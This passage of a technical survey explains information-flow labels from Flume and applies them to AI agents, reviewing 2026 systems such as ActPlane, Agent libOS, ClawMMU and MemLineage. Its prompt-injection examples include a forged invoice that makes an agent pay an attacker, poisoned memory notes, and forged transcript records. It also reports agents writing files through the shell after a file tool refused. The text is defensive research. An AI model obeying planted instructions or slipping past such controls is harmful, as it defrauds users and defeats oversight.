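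Flume builds its labels from *tags*, which have no meaning of their own. Each process p has a set of secrecy tags, S_p, and a set of integrity tags, I_p. If a secrecy tag is in S_p, the kernel assumes that p has seen data with that tag. If an integrity tag is in I_p, some authorised process has vouched for every input to p. For processes without special privileges, p may send a message to q only if

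S_p ⊆ S_q and I_q ⊆ I_p.

The first condition stops secrets from reaching a process that lacks their tags. The second stops q from receiving data that is missing one or more of q's integrity tags.

To express T and U, the company needs one integrity tag, v, for "vouched for". A process with I = {v} is at T, and a process with I = ∅ is at U. The second condition then gives the familiar result:

| Sender p | Receiver q | I_q ⊆ I_p | Message |
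|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | {v} ⊆ {v} is true | Delivered |
| T | U | ∅ ⊆ {v} is true | Delivered |
| U | U | ∅ ⊆ ∅ is true | Delivered |
| U | T | {v} ⊆ ∅ is false | Dropped |

More trust means more tags in Flume, so I_q ⊆ I_p corresponds to L(p) ⊑ L(q), and the join of two integrity labels is their intersection. This makes the default safe, because a source outside Flume's control, such as the network, has no tags, and its data arrives as U even if the administrator overlooked it. The user's keyboard is also an outside source, so the user's request reaches the planner as T only if a trusted login program receives and endorses it.

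A process needs a *capability*, a permission that the reference monitor records, to change its own labels. The capability t⁺ allows a process to add tag t, and t⁻ allows it to remove t. Let O_p be the capabilities that p holds. A change from label L to label L′ is safe only if

{L′ − L}⁺ ∪ {L − L′}⁻ ⊆ O_p.

In words, p must hold the "plus" capability for every tag it adds and the "minus" capability for every tag it removes.

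To read the mail reader's summary, the planner must change its label from {v} to ∅, which requires v⁻. The company can safely give v⁻ to every process, because removing v only reduces trust. Returning to {v} requires v⁺, which the planner doesn't have, so it stays at U. Contamination in Flume takes two steps, because a process must give up its tag before untrusted data can reach it.

### The right to add a tag is the right to promote

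Adding v moves a process from U to T, so the capability v⁺ is the privilege to promote. When a process tries to add v, the reference monitor checks for that capability and doesn't examine the data. Krohn and colleagues describe adding v as endorsing the process's current state, including everything it has read.

A sanitiser in the invoice example would hold both v⁺ and v⁻. It could drop to U, receive the email, return to T and send the amount to the planner. Flume lets it skip the label changes. If D_p is the set of tags for which p holds both capabilities, the full rule for a message from p to q is

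S_p − D_p ⊆ S_q ∪ D_q and I_q − D_q ⊆ I_p ∪ D_p.

The rule permits exactly those messages that the two processes could have exchanged by changing their labels, sending the message and changing back. For the sanitiser, D = {v}, and for the other two processes, D = ∅. The secrecy tags play no part here, so the integrity half decides each case:

- **Mail reader to sanitiser.** {v} − {v} ⊆ ∅ is true, so the email gets through.
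- **Sanitiser to planner.** {v} ⊆ {v} ∪ {v} is true, so the amount gets through and counts as T.
- **Mail reader to planner.** {v} ⊆ ∅ is false, so the email can't go around the sanitiser.

A sanitiser that copied the whole email to the planner would pass the same checks, so the sanitiser is part of the trusted computing base for this tag, as is every other process that holds v⁺. An auditor needs only the list of those processes to find out which ones could have promoted bad data.

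The planner must not hold v⁺. If a language model could request v⁺ as one of its tools, an attacker's email could cause it to use the capability and return to T with the attacker's text still in its context. Flume lets a process give up a capability, and a launcher can start the planner without it. A process that holds v⁺ can also pass it to any process it may send messages to, so each holder must be trusted to pass it only to suitable processes, as well as to check data properly.

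Flume has two features that limit accidental promotion. A privileged process must mark each channel on which it will use its privilege, so the sanitiser could accept email through one pipe only. An administrator can also tie a capability to a program file, so that a process receives v⁺ only by running that program, and only if its integrity label meets a set minimum.

Promotion can work by restricting what a program reads, without inspecting data. In one of the paper's examples, an administrator, Charlie, wants to edit a sensitive system file but worries that someone may have tampered with his editor. A *certifier*, which holds the capability v⁺, starts a process with the tag v, removes the capability from that process and has it run the editor. The process can read only programs, libraries and settings that also have v, so untrusted code can't affect the edit. The certifier never looks at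 what Charlie types. The certification of programs in Clark and Wilson's 1987 integrity model rests on a similar separation between approving a program and running it.

### A wiki under Flume

To test Flume, the researchers built FlumeWiki, a version of the MoinMoin wiki that runs on it. They wrote about 1,000 lines for a new security module and changed about 1,000 of MoinMoin's 91,000 lines. For each request, the module starts a separate process to run the wiki code. That process can read the user's private pages, but only the module holds the capability to release them to the user's browser. The wiki code gets the capability to change a protected page only when the request is for an edit. At least two of MoinMoin's known permission bugs still made the wiki code behave incorrectly, but Flume stopped them from revealing private pages. The work also exposed a new flaw in the original MoinMoin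 that let users discover that a secret page existed by trying to create one with the same name.

FlumeWiki also uses integrity tags to protect pages from faulty add-ons. Every file in the basic wiki software has a particular tag, and the process that produces a page starts with that tag. If the process removed the tag to load an add-on, the security module could no longer receive its output. A reader therefore knows that only the basic software handled the page. But the tag covers only the code that handled the page, not the text a visitor typed, so an agent that trusted the page would still be vulnerable to instructions hidden in that text.

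FlumeWiki served 18.8 pages per second, 43% fewer than MoinMoin's 33.2, and its throughput for edits was 34% lower. Each page took about 40 milliseconds longer. Most of the slowdown came from passing hundreds of system calls per page through the reference monitor, so a design inside the kernel, like LOMAC's, could be faster. Flume's delay would hardly matter for an agent that waits seconds for a language model to answer.

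Flume blocked the wiki's search index, translations and visit counters as leaks because they share data between users through common files. The team didn't adapt these features, each of which would have needed its own trusted component. CamFlow, a later system from the University of Cambridge, implements secrecy and integrity tags like Flume's in a Linux security module and records how data moved.

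These systems all label a whole process. Once an agent session has read one email, the whole session is at U, including the parts of its memory that came from the user. *Laminar*, a later design that combines operating-system labels with labels inside a program, criticises whole-process labelling as inefficient for tracking data through a program's internal structures.

### Timing, shared resources and silence

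Krohn and Tromer proved that a mathematical model of Flume has the noninterference property, apart from what privileged processes choose to release. They wrote the proof for secrecy and state that it also applies to integrity. The proof doesn't show that Flume's code follows the model. The model also leaves out the processor, memory, disk and network hardware, so the proof can't rule out channels that use them.

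Timing is the hardest of these channels to close. An untrusted process can slow down a trusted one by keeping the processor busy. If the planner asked two trusted services for a supplier's details and used whichever answer came first, the mail reader might influence the choice without sending a message. Krohn and colleagues assume that processes don't leak data through timing. HiStar's wrap program limits the damage by stopping the virus scanner after a set time. Programs can also leak data by filling a disk or using up another shared resource. HiStar controls this by giving every object a storage quota, while Flume leaves the channel open.

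Sometimes a system has to let a little information through. For example, a Unix shell has to detect when a program it started has finished, even if that program has read private data. HiStar's Unix library provides gates that can release this information, along with requests for more storage and the names of new files. The owner of a category decides whether to allow these gates, and wrap doesn't create the standard one for the scanner.

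Acknowledgements cause a similar difficulty. An ordinary pipe lets the sender detect when the receiver has fallen behind, so information flows back to the sender. If the planner at T gives the mail reader at U a task, Flume hides this information from the planner by holding a limited amount of unread data and silently discarding the rest. The planner can't find out whether its instructions arrived unless a privileged process reports back.

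Labels also can't make a process send anything. If the planner is waiting for an amount from the sanitiser, an attacker who controls the mail reader can keep it waiting by never forwarding the email. This only delays the payment if the planner does nothing until the amount arrives. But if the planner gives up after ten minutes and pays an estimate based on last month's bill, the attacker can choose between the invoiced amount and the estimate by forwarding or withholding the email. The sanitiser can make that choice visible by always replying at a fixed time, either with an amount or with a message that it has no valid invoice. The policy can then specify what the planner should do after each reply, with paying nothing as a possible default.

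## Enforcing process labels on AI agents

HiStar and Flume label ordinary programs, whose effects all pass through one operating system. By contrast, an agent's model usually runs on a provider's servers, its tools may be local programs or remote services, and its notes may last for months. A company that wants to apply the contamination rule to its office assistant therefore has to decide where to enforce it. It could check the system calls that local programs make, the tool calls and messages that the agent runtime carries, or the notes that a memory store keeps between sessions.

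Widely used coding agents have little of this protection. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for agent counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-systems textbooks. They judged that 65 had no counterpart and only 11 had a fully equivalent one. They also ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI to test whether boundaries hold, not how often attacks succeed. Access checks were built into individual tools, so an agent could write to a file through the shell after its file tool had refused the same write.

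### Where to put the boundary

A local program has to make a system call to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. A kernel at the system-call boundary can therefore check everything the agent starts on the machine, however indirectly. Suppose the agent writes and runs a script that includes a git commit. The runtime receives only a request to run the script, but the operating system receives a separate request to start git.

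System calls reveal much less about remote services. A payment through a bank's website reaches the operating system as encrypted traffic to the bank. The kernel can block the connection, but it can't distinguish a transfer from a balance enquiry. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in tests of its system-call monitor, which missed agents that uploaded files to a web service or changed a database inside a service's container. The kernel also can't separate agent sessions that run inside one operating-system process, so if the planner and the mail reader share a process, they share a label.

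The agent runtime receives details that the operating system lacks, such as the name of each tool, its arguments and the messages between agents, so it can allow a balance enquiry and refuse a transfer. But it cannot track what happens after a tool starts another program. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that gives agents a fixed set of Git operations and disables the hooks through which Git can run other programs. If the agent may also run an interpreter such as Python, that interpreter can still call Git directly with the user's full authority.

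A memory store can record which documents and earlier notes went into each new note. It can't check actions that involve no stored memory, and an agent with a shell can bypass the store by saving a note as an ordinary file.

| Boundary | What the kernel can check | What bypasses it |
|---|---|---|
| System calls | Local programs, files and network connections, including those that a script starts | Actions inside remote services; the purpose of encrypted requests |
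| Agent runtime | Tool calls, arguments and messages between agents | Programs that a tool starts; services that the agent reaches through the shell |
| Memory store | Notes, their sources and their retrieval | Notes in ordinary files; actions that don't depend on stored notes |

Because the gaps differ, a company can use one boundary to close a gap in another. For example, the runtime could check the planner's label before each payment, while the operating system lets only the runtime connect to the bank. A script written by a contaminated agent then can't bypass the check by connecting to the bank directly.

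### The model's context

None of these boundaries shows which parts of its context a language model used. If the context contains inputs x₁ to xₙ, the output y must therefore take the join of all their labels:

L(y) = L(x₁) ⊔ L(x₂) ⊔ … ⊔ L(xₙ).

The label applies to the whole output. Suppose the planner has the user's request, the supplier register and an outside email in its context, and writes a payment request with an account number. The number may match the register, but the email could have determined whether the planner requested a payment at all, so the payment request is labelled U. Zhang's runtime follows this rule and keeps a label even when the model appears not to have used the labelled text.

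The inputs include everything in the context, not only documents the agent retrieved. A tool's description is an input, and if an outside company wrote it, it should be U. Session summaries are also inputs. When a conversation grows too long, agent software often asks the model to replace older messages with a summary. That summary needs the join of the labels of everything it replaced, or the agent could clear its own label by filling its context.

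### ActPlane: labels in the Linux kernel

ActPlane, which Zheng and colleagues presented in June 2026, enforces labels at the system-call boundary. It uses eBPF, a Linux facility for loading small programs into a running kernel. ActPlane attaches these programs to kernel hooks, so they run whenever a process starts a program, creates a child process, exits, connects to a server, or opens, reads, writes or deletes a file. The part inside the kernel is about 1,800 lines of C.

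An administrator or agent first declares *sources*, which can be programs, file paths or network endpoints. Each source has a label, and a process, file or endpoint can carry several labels at once. ActPlane stores them as a 64-bit mask, a number in which each binary digit stands for one label. Suppose the last digit stands for incoming email and the one before it for a file of passwords. If a process with the mask 01 reads a file with the mask 10, its new mask is

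01 OR 10 = 11.

The bitwise OR of two masks has a 1 wherever either mask has one, so it represents the union of the two sets of sources. This union is the join for labels that name where data came from. The processor can compute the OR in a single operation.

Labels spread through five kinds of system call: fork (creating a child process), exec (running a program), read, write and connect. The first four follow the contamination rule, and connect carries labels between a process and a network endpoint.

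A rule names a label, an operation and an effect. For example, a rule can forbid network connections by any process that has received data from the file .env, where developers often keep passwords. The process can still read the file. A process accumulates labels and doesn't lose them unless the author of a rule clears that rule's labels. A new subprocess can start without the labels it would otherwise inherit.

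A rule's *block* effect refuses the system call before it happens, its *kill* effect ends the process after the operation, and its *notify* effect lets the operation go ahead and sends the agent a message. Only *block* suits a consequential action such as a payment, since killing the process afterwards may not bring the money back. Rules can also depend on earlier events. For example, one rule allows a commit only if the project's tests have passed since the last change to the code.

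ActPlane lets agents write their own rules, because an instruction such as "run the tests" has to become a particular command in a particular project. An agent that could also delete rules could free itself, so Zheng and colleagues group processes into *policy domains*. A child domain D has the rules

policy(D) = policy(parent of D) ∪ local(D).

The agent can add to local(D), but it can't remove or weaken an inherited rule. Some rules exempt processes with a certain label, and the kernel stops the agent from creating a label that would satisfy such an exemption. This restriction resembles withholding Flume's capability v⁺ from the planner.

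Only rules that a privileged process loads before the agent starts carry a security guarantee. Rules the agent writes for itself later mainly help a cooperative agent avoid mistakes, because a compromised agent may not write any. Even a guaranteed rule covers only the operation its author described. For example, a ban on running git doesn't stop a different program that makes commits in the same format, although the kernel can still check that program's writes and connections.

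### How well ActPlane worked

Zheng and colleagues collected the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for coding agents. The files contained 1,361 policies, and 607 of them concerned events that ActPlane can check. For the main test, the researchers sampled 38 of these policies from 15 projects. An AI agent wrote five traces (records of realistic coding work) for each policy. Two traces complied with the policy, and the other three broke it through a direct tool call, a script, or a side effect hidden in a harmless-looking file.

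The researchers replayed the 190 traces and let the tested agent take up to five further steps. A trace with a violation counted as correct only if the agent then moved back towards compliance. A compliant trace counted as correct if nothing wrongly interfered with it.

| System | Correct outcomes | Violations corrected (of 114) | Compliant traces completed (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that filters tool calls | 48.4% | 44 | 48 |
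| Fixed patterns for tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 48 |
| FIDES, with labels on tool calls | 48.9% | 41 | 52 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 75 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 58 |

The three systems that check tool calls detected 34–40% of violations, compared with 77.2% for ActPlane, and they caught almost none of the hidden ones. This is good evidence that checking tool calls isn't enough when an agent can write and run programs.

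The overall score is harder to interpret as a measure of security. With its explanations removed, ActPlane still detected 75.4% of violations, nearly as many as before, but its correct outcomes fell to 53.7%. Most of the difference came from messages such as "run npm test first", which helped the agent correct itself. For a company that wants to stop a fraudulent payment, whether the payment went through matters much more than whether the agent behaved well afterwards. The detection rate doesn't show whether the payment was stopped either, because detection includes rules that only notify. When an agent translated all 607 policies, 66% of the resulting clauses were notify-only.

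The test also had no attacker trying to get around the labels. Its rules were mostly project rules, such as running tests before a commit. The same language model ran the tested agent and judged the outcomes. The researchers checked the cases it flagged and 50 random ones, and agreed with it each time. A repeat with a second model gave ActPlane 77.4%. The researchers also showed the rule-writing agent the 28 violations that had ended badly and let it revise its rules, which fixed 26 of them. They tested the revised rules on the same traces, so the result shows that the rules are easy to repair, but not how well they would handle new violations.

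ActPlane slowed a replay of agent tool actions by 1.9% with 32 rules loaded. A Linux kernel build, which makes far more system calls, took 6.5% longer with 32 rules and up to 8.4% longer with 100. No rule fired during these measurements. These slowdowns are small enough that they are unlikely to affect whether a company uses labels.

A separate test used 361 tasks from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of office and personal-assistant work. The tasks require unsafe side effects, such as leaking credentials or tampering with financial records. Before each run, another agent read the task description and wrote rules against the dangerous operations it could identify. For 58 tasks, it found no rules to write. ActPlane then loaded the rules as inherited rules, which the working agent couldn't weaken.

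Of the 106 tasks in which the agent behaved unsafely without ActPlane, 28 still ended unsafely with it, a reduction of 74%. In those 28, the agent caused harm through a chat message, through the contents of a file, or inside a remote service. ActPlane also fired on 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

We can learn little from these results about indirect prompt injection. The danger in OpenAgentSafety was in the request itself, so the rule-writing agent could read about it in advance. A hidden instruction in an invoice appears only after work has begun, and a description of the task ("pay this morning's invoice") doesn't reveal it. A general rule against payments by contaminated processes would apply without advance knowledge of the instruction, but the test didn't evaluate such a rule.

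### Agent libOS: labels in the runtime

Agent libOS is a research runtime that manages agents much as an operating system manages programs. Each agent process has its own memory, permissions and message queue, and the runtime keeps the labels where the model can't edit them. The labels cover confidentiality and integrity. When the runtime combines data, the result gets the highest sensitivity and lowest integrity of any input.

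A process needs permission for an operation, and the data involved must pass a separate check. If the data has label ℓ, the recipient is s and the operation is r, the main part of that check is

(s may receive ℓ, or a person approves this one disclosure) and integrity(ℓ) ≥ minimum(r).

The minimum serves as the action limit M(a), and approving a disclosure doesn't waive it. For example, an employee may agree to send confidential figures to the bank, but this doesn't make payment details from an outside email trusted.

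Zhang calls a recipient a *sink*, which can be a remote service, a file, a shell or the language model's provider. The software that hosts the agents keeps a registry of sinks and the data each may receive. The runtime treats an unregistered recipient as untrusted, and the model can't make a web address trusted by describing it as trusted in a tool call. An operation must declare every recipient, so if the assistant copies a second person into an email, both people must be cleared. The registry mainly protects confidentiality, but it also lets the kernel reliably determine where an action is going.

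Messages between agents keep their labels, and each process has a set of labels it may receive, like an Asbestos receive label. The planner therefore can't get a trusted version of an email by asking another agent to read it and pass it on. Raising the integrity of a stored object requires a special permission for that object, which the runtime's standard memory tools can't request.

All this depends on a large trusted computing base, which includes the runtime, the Python interpreter, the database, the host operating system and any person who approves a release. Zhang also has to trust service providers to respect their declared boundaries. A tool server on the same machine runs as native code with the host account's permissions, so the runtime can't confine it. A company would also need protection at the system-call boundary for such programs.

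In 33 scripted safety tasks, Agent libOS allowed no unauthorised effects in 119 and refused none that it should have allowed. A simple wrapper around the same tools allowed 20 unauthorised effects out of 29. Since the scripts fixed every action in advance and the wrapper deliberately left out the checks, the comparison mostly confirms that the checks work as designed. Zhang also ran a real model on 12 longer tasks, all of which ended safely and successfully. Six of them contained injected instructions, but the model might have ignored those even without the labels, which Zhang did not test.

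### Why stored notes must keep their labels

A process label normally disappears when the process ends. If the agent's notes outlive the process without a label, an attack hidden in them can take effect in a later session. *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forged invoice containing an instruction to use a certain bank account for all future payments. The agent saves a summary of the invoice to memory. Weeks later, in a new session, the agent reads the summary, which now looks like its own note, and pays the attacker.

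Their design labels each piece of memory with its owner, the tasks that may use it, its origins and its *authority*. The lowest authority, Evidence, covers tool results and web pages, which the model may read but not use to justify an action. The highest, Policy, covers what the owner has approved. Under the *inheritance rule*, a new note gets the lowest authority among its inputs and lists all of them as its origins.

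The rule also counts the model itself as an input with the lowest authority. In the notation of T and U, a note that the model writes from x₁ to xₙ has the label

L(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ L(xₙ) ⊔ U = U.

ClawMMU is stricter than the contamination rule. Suppose a planner at T reads the supplier register and writes down the monthly fee. The contamination rule would let the next session treat the note as trusted, but ClawMMU wouldn't, because the model may have got the fee wrong. Only the owner can raise the note's authority, by approving it directly or through an approval given in advance. Requiring approval protects against invented account numbers as well as injected ones, but people asked to approve too many notes may stop reading them.

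ClawMMU checks these records at four points. In the forged invoice example, they work as follows:

1. The invoice enters the model's context as Evidence, because it came from a tool.
2. The agent stores a summary, which inherits Evidence.
3. A later session retrieves the summary with the same authority, after checking whether the owner has since withdrawn any of its sources.
4. The agent requests a payment. The recipient's account traces back to Evidence, so the kernel refuses the payment unless the owner approves it.

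The third check uses a counter for each source. The invoice's counter starts at 0, and the summary records that number. If the owner reports the invoice as forged, the counter rises to 1, and the mismatch shows the summary is out of date. The system therefore doesn't have to find every copy in every backup. It keeps the current counters outside saved sessions, so restoring an old session can't undo the withdrawal.

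The fourth check covers only the arguments of a call, so an email could still influence whether the agent makes the call. ClawMMU therefore also uses the contamination rule for standing permissions, such as permission to pay the rent every month. They apply only if no untrusted content has entered the context that proposed the call. Hu and colleagues haven't implemented the design. They plan to measure how many attacks succeed and how often the owner has to approve something. Whether anyone can use the design may well depend on how often approval is needed.

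### MemLineage: signed labels

A stored label is useful only if an attacker can't rewrite it. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) requires the writer of each memory entry to sign it digitally. The signature covers the text, the trust level and the list of earlier entries that contributed to it. Changing the label afterwards invalidates the signature, and the system discards the entry when an agent tries to retrieve it.

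A signature identifies the writer of a note, but it doesn't show that the note's contents deserve trust. Ouyang and Hou demonstrated the difference with three scripted attacks. In the first, an unregistered writer plants an entry. In the second, a malicious entry arrives through a channel that the agent accepts, so it gets a valid signature. In the third, the agent signs its own summary of an untrusted document, and the summary later prompts a harmful action.

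| Defence | Unregistered writer | Accepted channel | Agent's own summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Signatures only | Blocked | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Signatures and inherited labels | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

This test used no live model, so the table shows how the mechanisms respond to fixed attacks, not how often real attacks would work. In a small trial with a live model, GPT-5.3-Codex, the agent sent an email prompted by an untrusted document in 25% of 20 runs without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With so few runs, the 95% interval for the MemLineage result extends up to 16%.

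MemLineage's inheritance rule can be looser than a join. Each link from a parent entry p to a new entry c has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1, which estimates how much p influenced c. Higher trust numbers mean less trusted data, and the new entry gets

trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ },

where τ is a threshold that the operator chooses. If every weight is 1 and τ is below 1, every parent counts and the rule is an ordinary join. The scripted attacks used that setting. The operator can instead have a second language model estimate the weights, so that a note doesn't become untrusted because of a document that hardly affected it.

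The looser version can lose the label when an agent summarises a malicious document, then summarises the summary, and so on. Ouyang and Hou tested a schedule in which the weight of each link starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% at each step, giving 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. The fifth weight is below the threshold τ = 0.3, so the fifth summary has no parent that counts. MemLineage treats such an entry as *trusted*, and in the test the harmful action went ahead.

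Their proof that untrusted labels persist assumes that every link in the chain stays above the threshold τ. Using weights therefore requires judging whether the model used what it read, which process labels were meant to avoid. The operator can set τ to 0, so that any positive influence counts, and can refuse sensitive actions that are based on notes with no recorded parent. In the tests, however, this refusal blocked one of four harmless workflows, in which a user had directly stored a reminder to send an email.

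Signatures would also help with a weakness Li and colleagues found in all three coding agents they tested. When a session resumed, each agent loaded a forged record from its saved transcript as if the user had written it. A signed transcript would expose the forgery, provided the agent couldn't sign records as the user. But a coding agent's shell commands often run with the developer's permissions, so they could read a signing key kept among the developer's files. A separate process therefore has to hold the key, and the operating system has to block the agent's access to it.

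## How far contamination spreads, and what finer labels recover

Labels in these systems only move towards U, so a long task collects restrictions that much of its work doesn't need. Security researchers call this *label creep*. Suppose a process makes 20 tool calls and first reads untrusted data at call 3. Calls 3 to 20 then have the label U, which is 18 of the 20 calls. The kernel would refuse a payment at call 20 even if the payment had nothing to do with the untrusted data.

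If the first untrusted read comes at call k of m, it marks m − k + 1 calls. A single untrusted read that is equally likely to come at any call marks 10.5 of the 20 calls on average. Four untrusted reads at random calls mark 16.8 on average, because the first of them tends to come early.

Labels that name their sources also grow as data mixes, until most of them list almost every source and no longer help the kernel distinguish one piece of data from another. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion. A company can limit the spread by dividing work among more processes or by attaching labels to something smaller than a process.

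### Label creep across several agents

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how the arrangement of agents affects label creep. Each simulated task had 20 tool calls with random dependencies between them, assigned at random to five agents. When one agent needed another's output, the output travelled along the shortest route between them, and every agent on the route picked up the output's label. Each agent combined its labels by the join, and nothing could remove a label during the task.

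The simulation compared a mesh, in which every agent has a direct link to every other, with a ring, a star, a hierarchy and five random networks. In the star, all messages pass through one orchestrating agent. In the hierarchy, they pass through two managers and a supervisor. The baseline, G_min, has exactly the direct links that a given task needs. For a task run on a network G, the researchers defined

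loss(task, G) = (calls that introduce or carry the restrictive label) / (all calls)

excess loss(task, G) = loss(task, G) − loss(task, G_min).

By this measure, the single process above has a loss of 18/20, or 90%. The excess loss isolates the part due to the network.

When each task included four calls that introduced labels, the excess loss was about 5 percentage points for the star, 4 for the hierarchy and 3 for the ring. The mesh did as well as the baseline. An orchestrator picks up the label of everything it relays and can then spread that label to agents that never needed the data, whereas direct links between agents bypass the orchestrator.

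Across the nine fixed networks, the rank correlation between loss and density (the share of possible direct links that exist) was −0.96. A value of −1 would mean that a denser network always had a lower loss. Nine networks are enough to show the direction clearly, but a different selection could easily change the exact figure.

Increasing the number of agents from 5 to 20 also reduced the loss, since contamination in one agent's memory leaves the others clean. However, it adds channels to monitor. A mesh of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 links, so it grows from 10 links to 190. Giving the label-introducing tools to a few agents, instead of scattering them, lowered the loss in every layout. The excess loss of the star, hierarchy and ring rose, but only because the baseline loss fell even more than theirs did.

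These gains are limited. If 10 of the 20 calls introduce the label themselves, the loss can't fall below 50% in any network. Gregory and colleagues conclude that good design reduces label creep but can't prevent it, and that systems also need a controlled way to remove labels, which for trust labels means promotion.

The simulation used no language model, and its random dependencies may not resemble real office work. Its labels marked sensitivity, not trust, but the join works the same way for integrity, so the pattern of spread should carry over. The amount of lost work is harder to infer. A trust-based policy refuses only consequential actions, so many of the marked calls would still go ahead. But if the last call is the payment the user asked for, refusing it can make the whole task fail.

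### Labels on items instead of whole sessions

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, propose an agent operating system that attaches labels to individual memories. Their example is a session with three inputs, each labelled for both trust and secrecy:

| Input | Trust | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| The user's preference | Trusted | Public |
| A private email | Trusted | Secret |
| An excerpt from a web page | Untrusted | Public |
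| **Join for the whole session** | **Untrusted** | **Secret** |

If every memory from the session inherits the join of the session's labels, the agent can no longer treat the user's preference as trusted or share it freely. Zou and colleagues call labelling by session "sound" because it never misses contamination, but "unusable" because one web excerpt taints everything the agent remembers.

AgentKernel instead divides the conversation into segments whose sources it can identify, extracts possible memories, and works out which segments support each one. It then looks for the least restrictive label whose sources still support the memory, within a set tolerance. Sometimes two such labels exist and neither lies below the other. For example, a meeting date might appear in both the private email and the web page, so either source would be enough. AgentKernel keeps both labels as alternatives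 rather than joining them.

The user's preference now stays trusted, but only if the system has correctly identified where it came from. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can write content that blurs the boundaries between segments, so that a memory gets a more trusted label than it should. For example, an email might repeat the user's words with one detail changed, and the system might then credit the resulting note to the user. Zou and colleagues call reliable segmentation an open research problem.

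As a backstop, AgentKernel limits which files and network addresses each tool can reach, regardless of the labels. This would stop the agent from connecting to an unknown server because of a mislabelled memory, but it wouldn't stop a payment to the wrong account if the agent has permission to use the payment tool.

### Labels only from inputs that had an influence

The conservative rule for a model's output joins the labels of everything in the context. A more permissive rule joins only the labels of inputs that affected the output y:

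L(y) = ⊔ { L(xᵢ) : xᵢ influenced y }.

Siddiqui and colleagues proposed this approach in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025). According to *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026), it reduces label creep by propagating labels only from inputs *estimated* to have influenced the output. The agent loses some work if the estimate includes an input that had no influence, but if it leaves out one that did, an outsider's data gets the label T without passing through a sanitiser.

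*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists three ways to measure influence. A system could replace yes-or-no labels with a measure of how much information came from each source. It could remove or change an input and observe how the agent's actions change. Or it could examine the model's internal workings for a faithful account of how the model used its inputs.

### NeuroTaint: tracing influence after the event

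Cai and colleagues' NeuroTaint audits the log of an agent's run after the run finishes. It first builds a graph that follows data from each untrusted source through tool calls, stored memories and later sessions. For each sensitive call, it then looks for signs of the source in the call's arguments, starting with the check that needs the least computation. If it finds none, NeuroTaint gives a language model the agent's history and a copy with the source replaced by a neutral placeholder. It asks the model whether the agent would still have made the call, and counts a "no" as evidence that the source influenced the call.

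The researchers built a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted data influenced a sensitive call in half of them. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 influences:

| Main evidence needed | Influences found |
|---|---|
| A unique code, added to the source, appears in the call | 15 of 15 |
| The source and the call share some text | 45 of 45 |
| The call has a similar meaning in different words | 75 of 85 |
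| The call resembles one passage of a long source | 15 of 15 |
| The call would change without the source | 37 of 40 |

With 13 misses, NeuroTaint had a recall of 93.5%. It also raised 16 false alarms, so 92.1% of its warnings were correct. Most misses involved text that had been paraphrased repeatedly or had passed through memory, which left too little similarity to detect. Most false alarms came from calls that were on the same topic as the source or contained facts the model could have produced without it.

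FIDES, which tracks labels through tool calls, found 108 of the 200 influences and raised 106 false alarms on the same benchmark. False alarms are expected from a conservative rule. The 92 misses are more surprising, since a full join over every channel shouldn't miss anything, and they suggest that the labels didn't cover every channel. Cai and colleagues give the example of a stored note whose label disappeared when the session ended. FIDES flagged nothing in four frameworks, which accounts for 40 of the misses.

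An audit after the run can show which email led to a payment, but it can't stop the payment. Running the same checks before the payment would also give attackers a new target, because the judging model would read a history that contains the attacker's text. NeuroTaint replaces one source at a time, so it could miss the influence of two emails with the same instruction, because the agent would still act on one when the other was replaced.

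### Sightline: using the model's attention

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, estimate influence from inside the model. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, moves information between positions in its text through *attention*. As the model produces each token, many small components called attention heads each divide a total weight of 1 among the tokens available to them. For one head, write a(t, i) for the weight that output position t gives to token i. The attention paid to an input S, such as an email in the prompt, is the sum over its tokens:

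m(t, S) = Σ a(t, i), for all i in S.

Xu and colleagues prove that a small change to an input can affect a transformer's output only along paths of attention. If no later position attended to an input, a small change to it would therefore not affect the output. In practice, no input can be completely ruled out as an influence, because the model gives every input at least a little attention.

A low attention weight doesn't prove that an input has no influence either. The researchers construct a head that gives an input a weight of about two billionths, but its output would change if the input had a different value. This is possible because the input's content helps determine how much attention it receives. It matters for noninterference, which depends on what the agent would have done with a different email. A head can also attend strongly to an input without using it, so strong attention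 doesn't prove influence.

Sightline therefore learns which attention patterns indicate that the model used an input. For each attention head, it records the average and peak attention to the input, and the input's share of all attention to the prompt. A simple classifier turns these numbers into a score. To label the training and test data, three language models read each prompt and output, discussed whether the output reflected the input, and decided by majority.

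The remaining step is to choose a cut-off below which Sightline drops an input's label. Let α be the share of real influences that the operator is willing to miss. Sightline takes n groups of code repositories, draws one real influence from each, and sorts their scores. The cut-off is the k-th lowest score, where

k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋.

With 1,000 groups and α = 1%, k is 10, so the cut-off is the tenth-lowest score. A new influence falls below it with probability at most 1%. This bound holds on average, and only if the new cases are *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning roughly that they come from the same mix of cases.

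On prompts from 2,103 unseen groups of repositories, Sightline missed about 1% of real influences and removed 43.9–65.6% of the unnecessary labels, depending on which of four open models produced the output. Only 12–14% of the inputs had no influence on the output, so Sightline removed labels from roughly 5–9% of all inputs. A model call with several untrusted inputs stays at U unless Sightline clears all of them.

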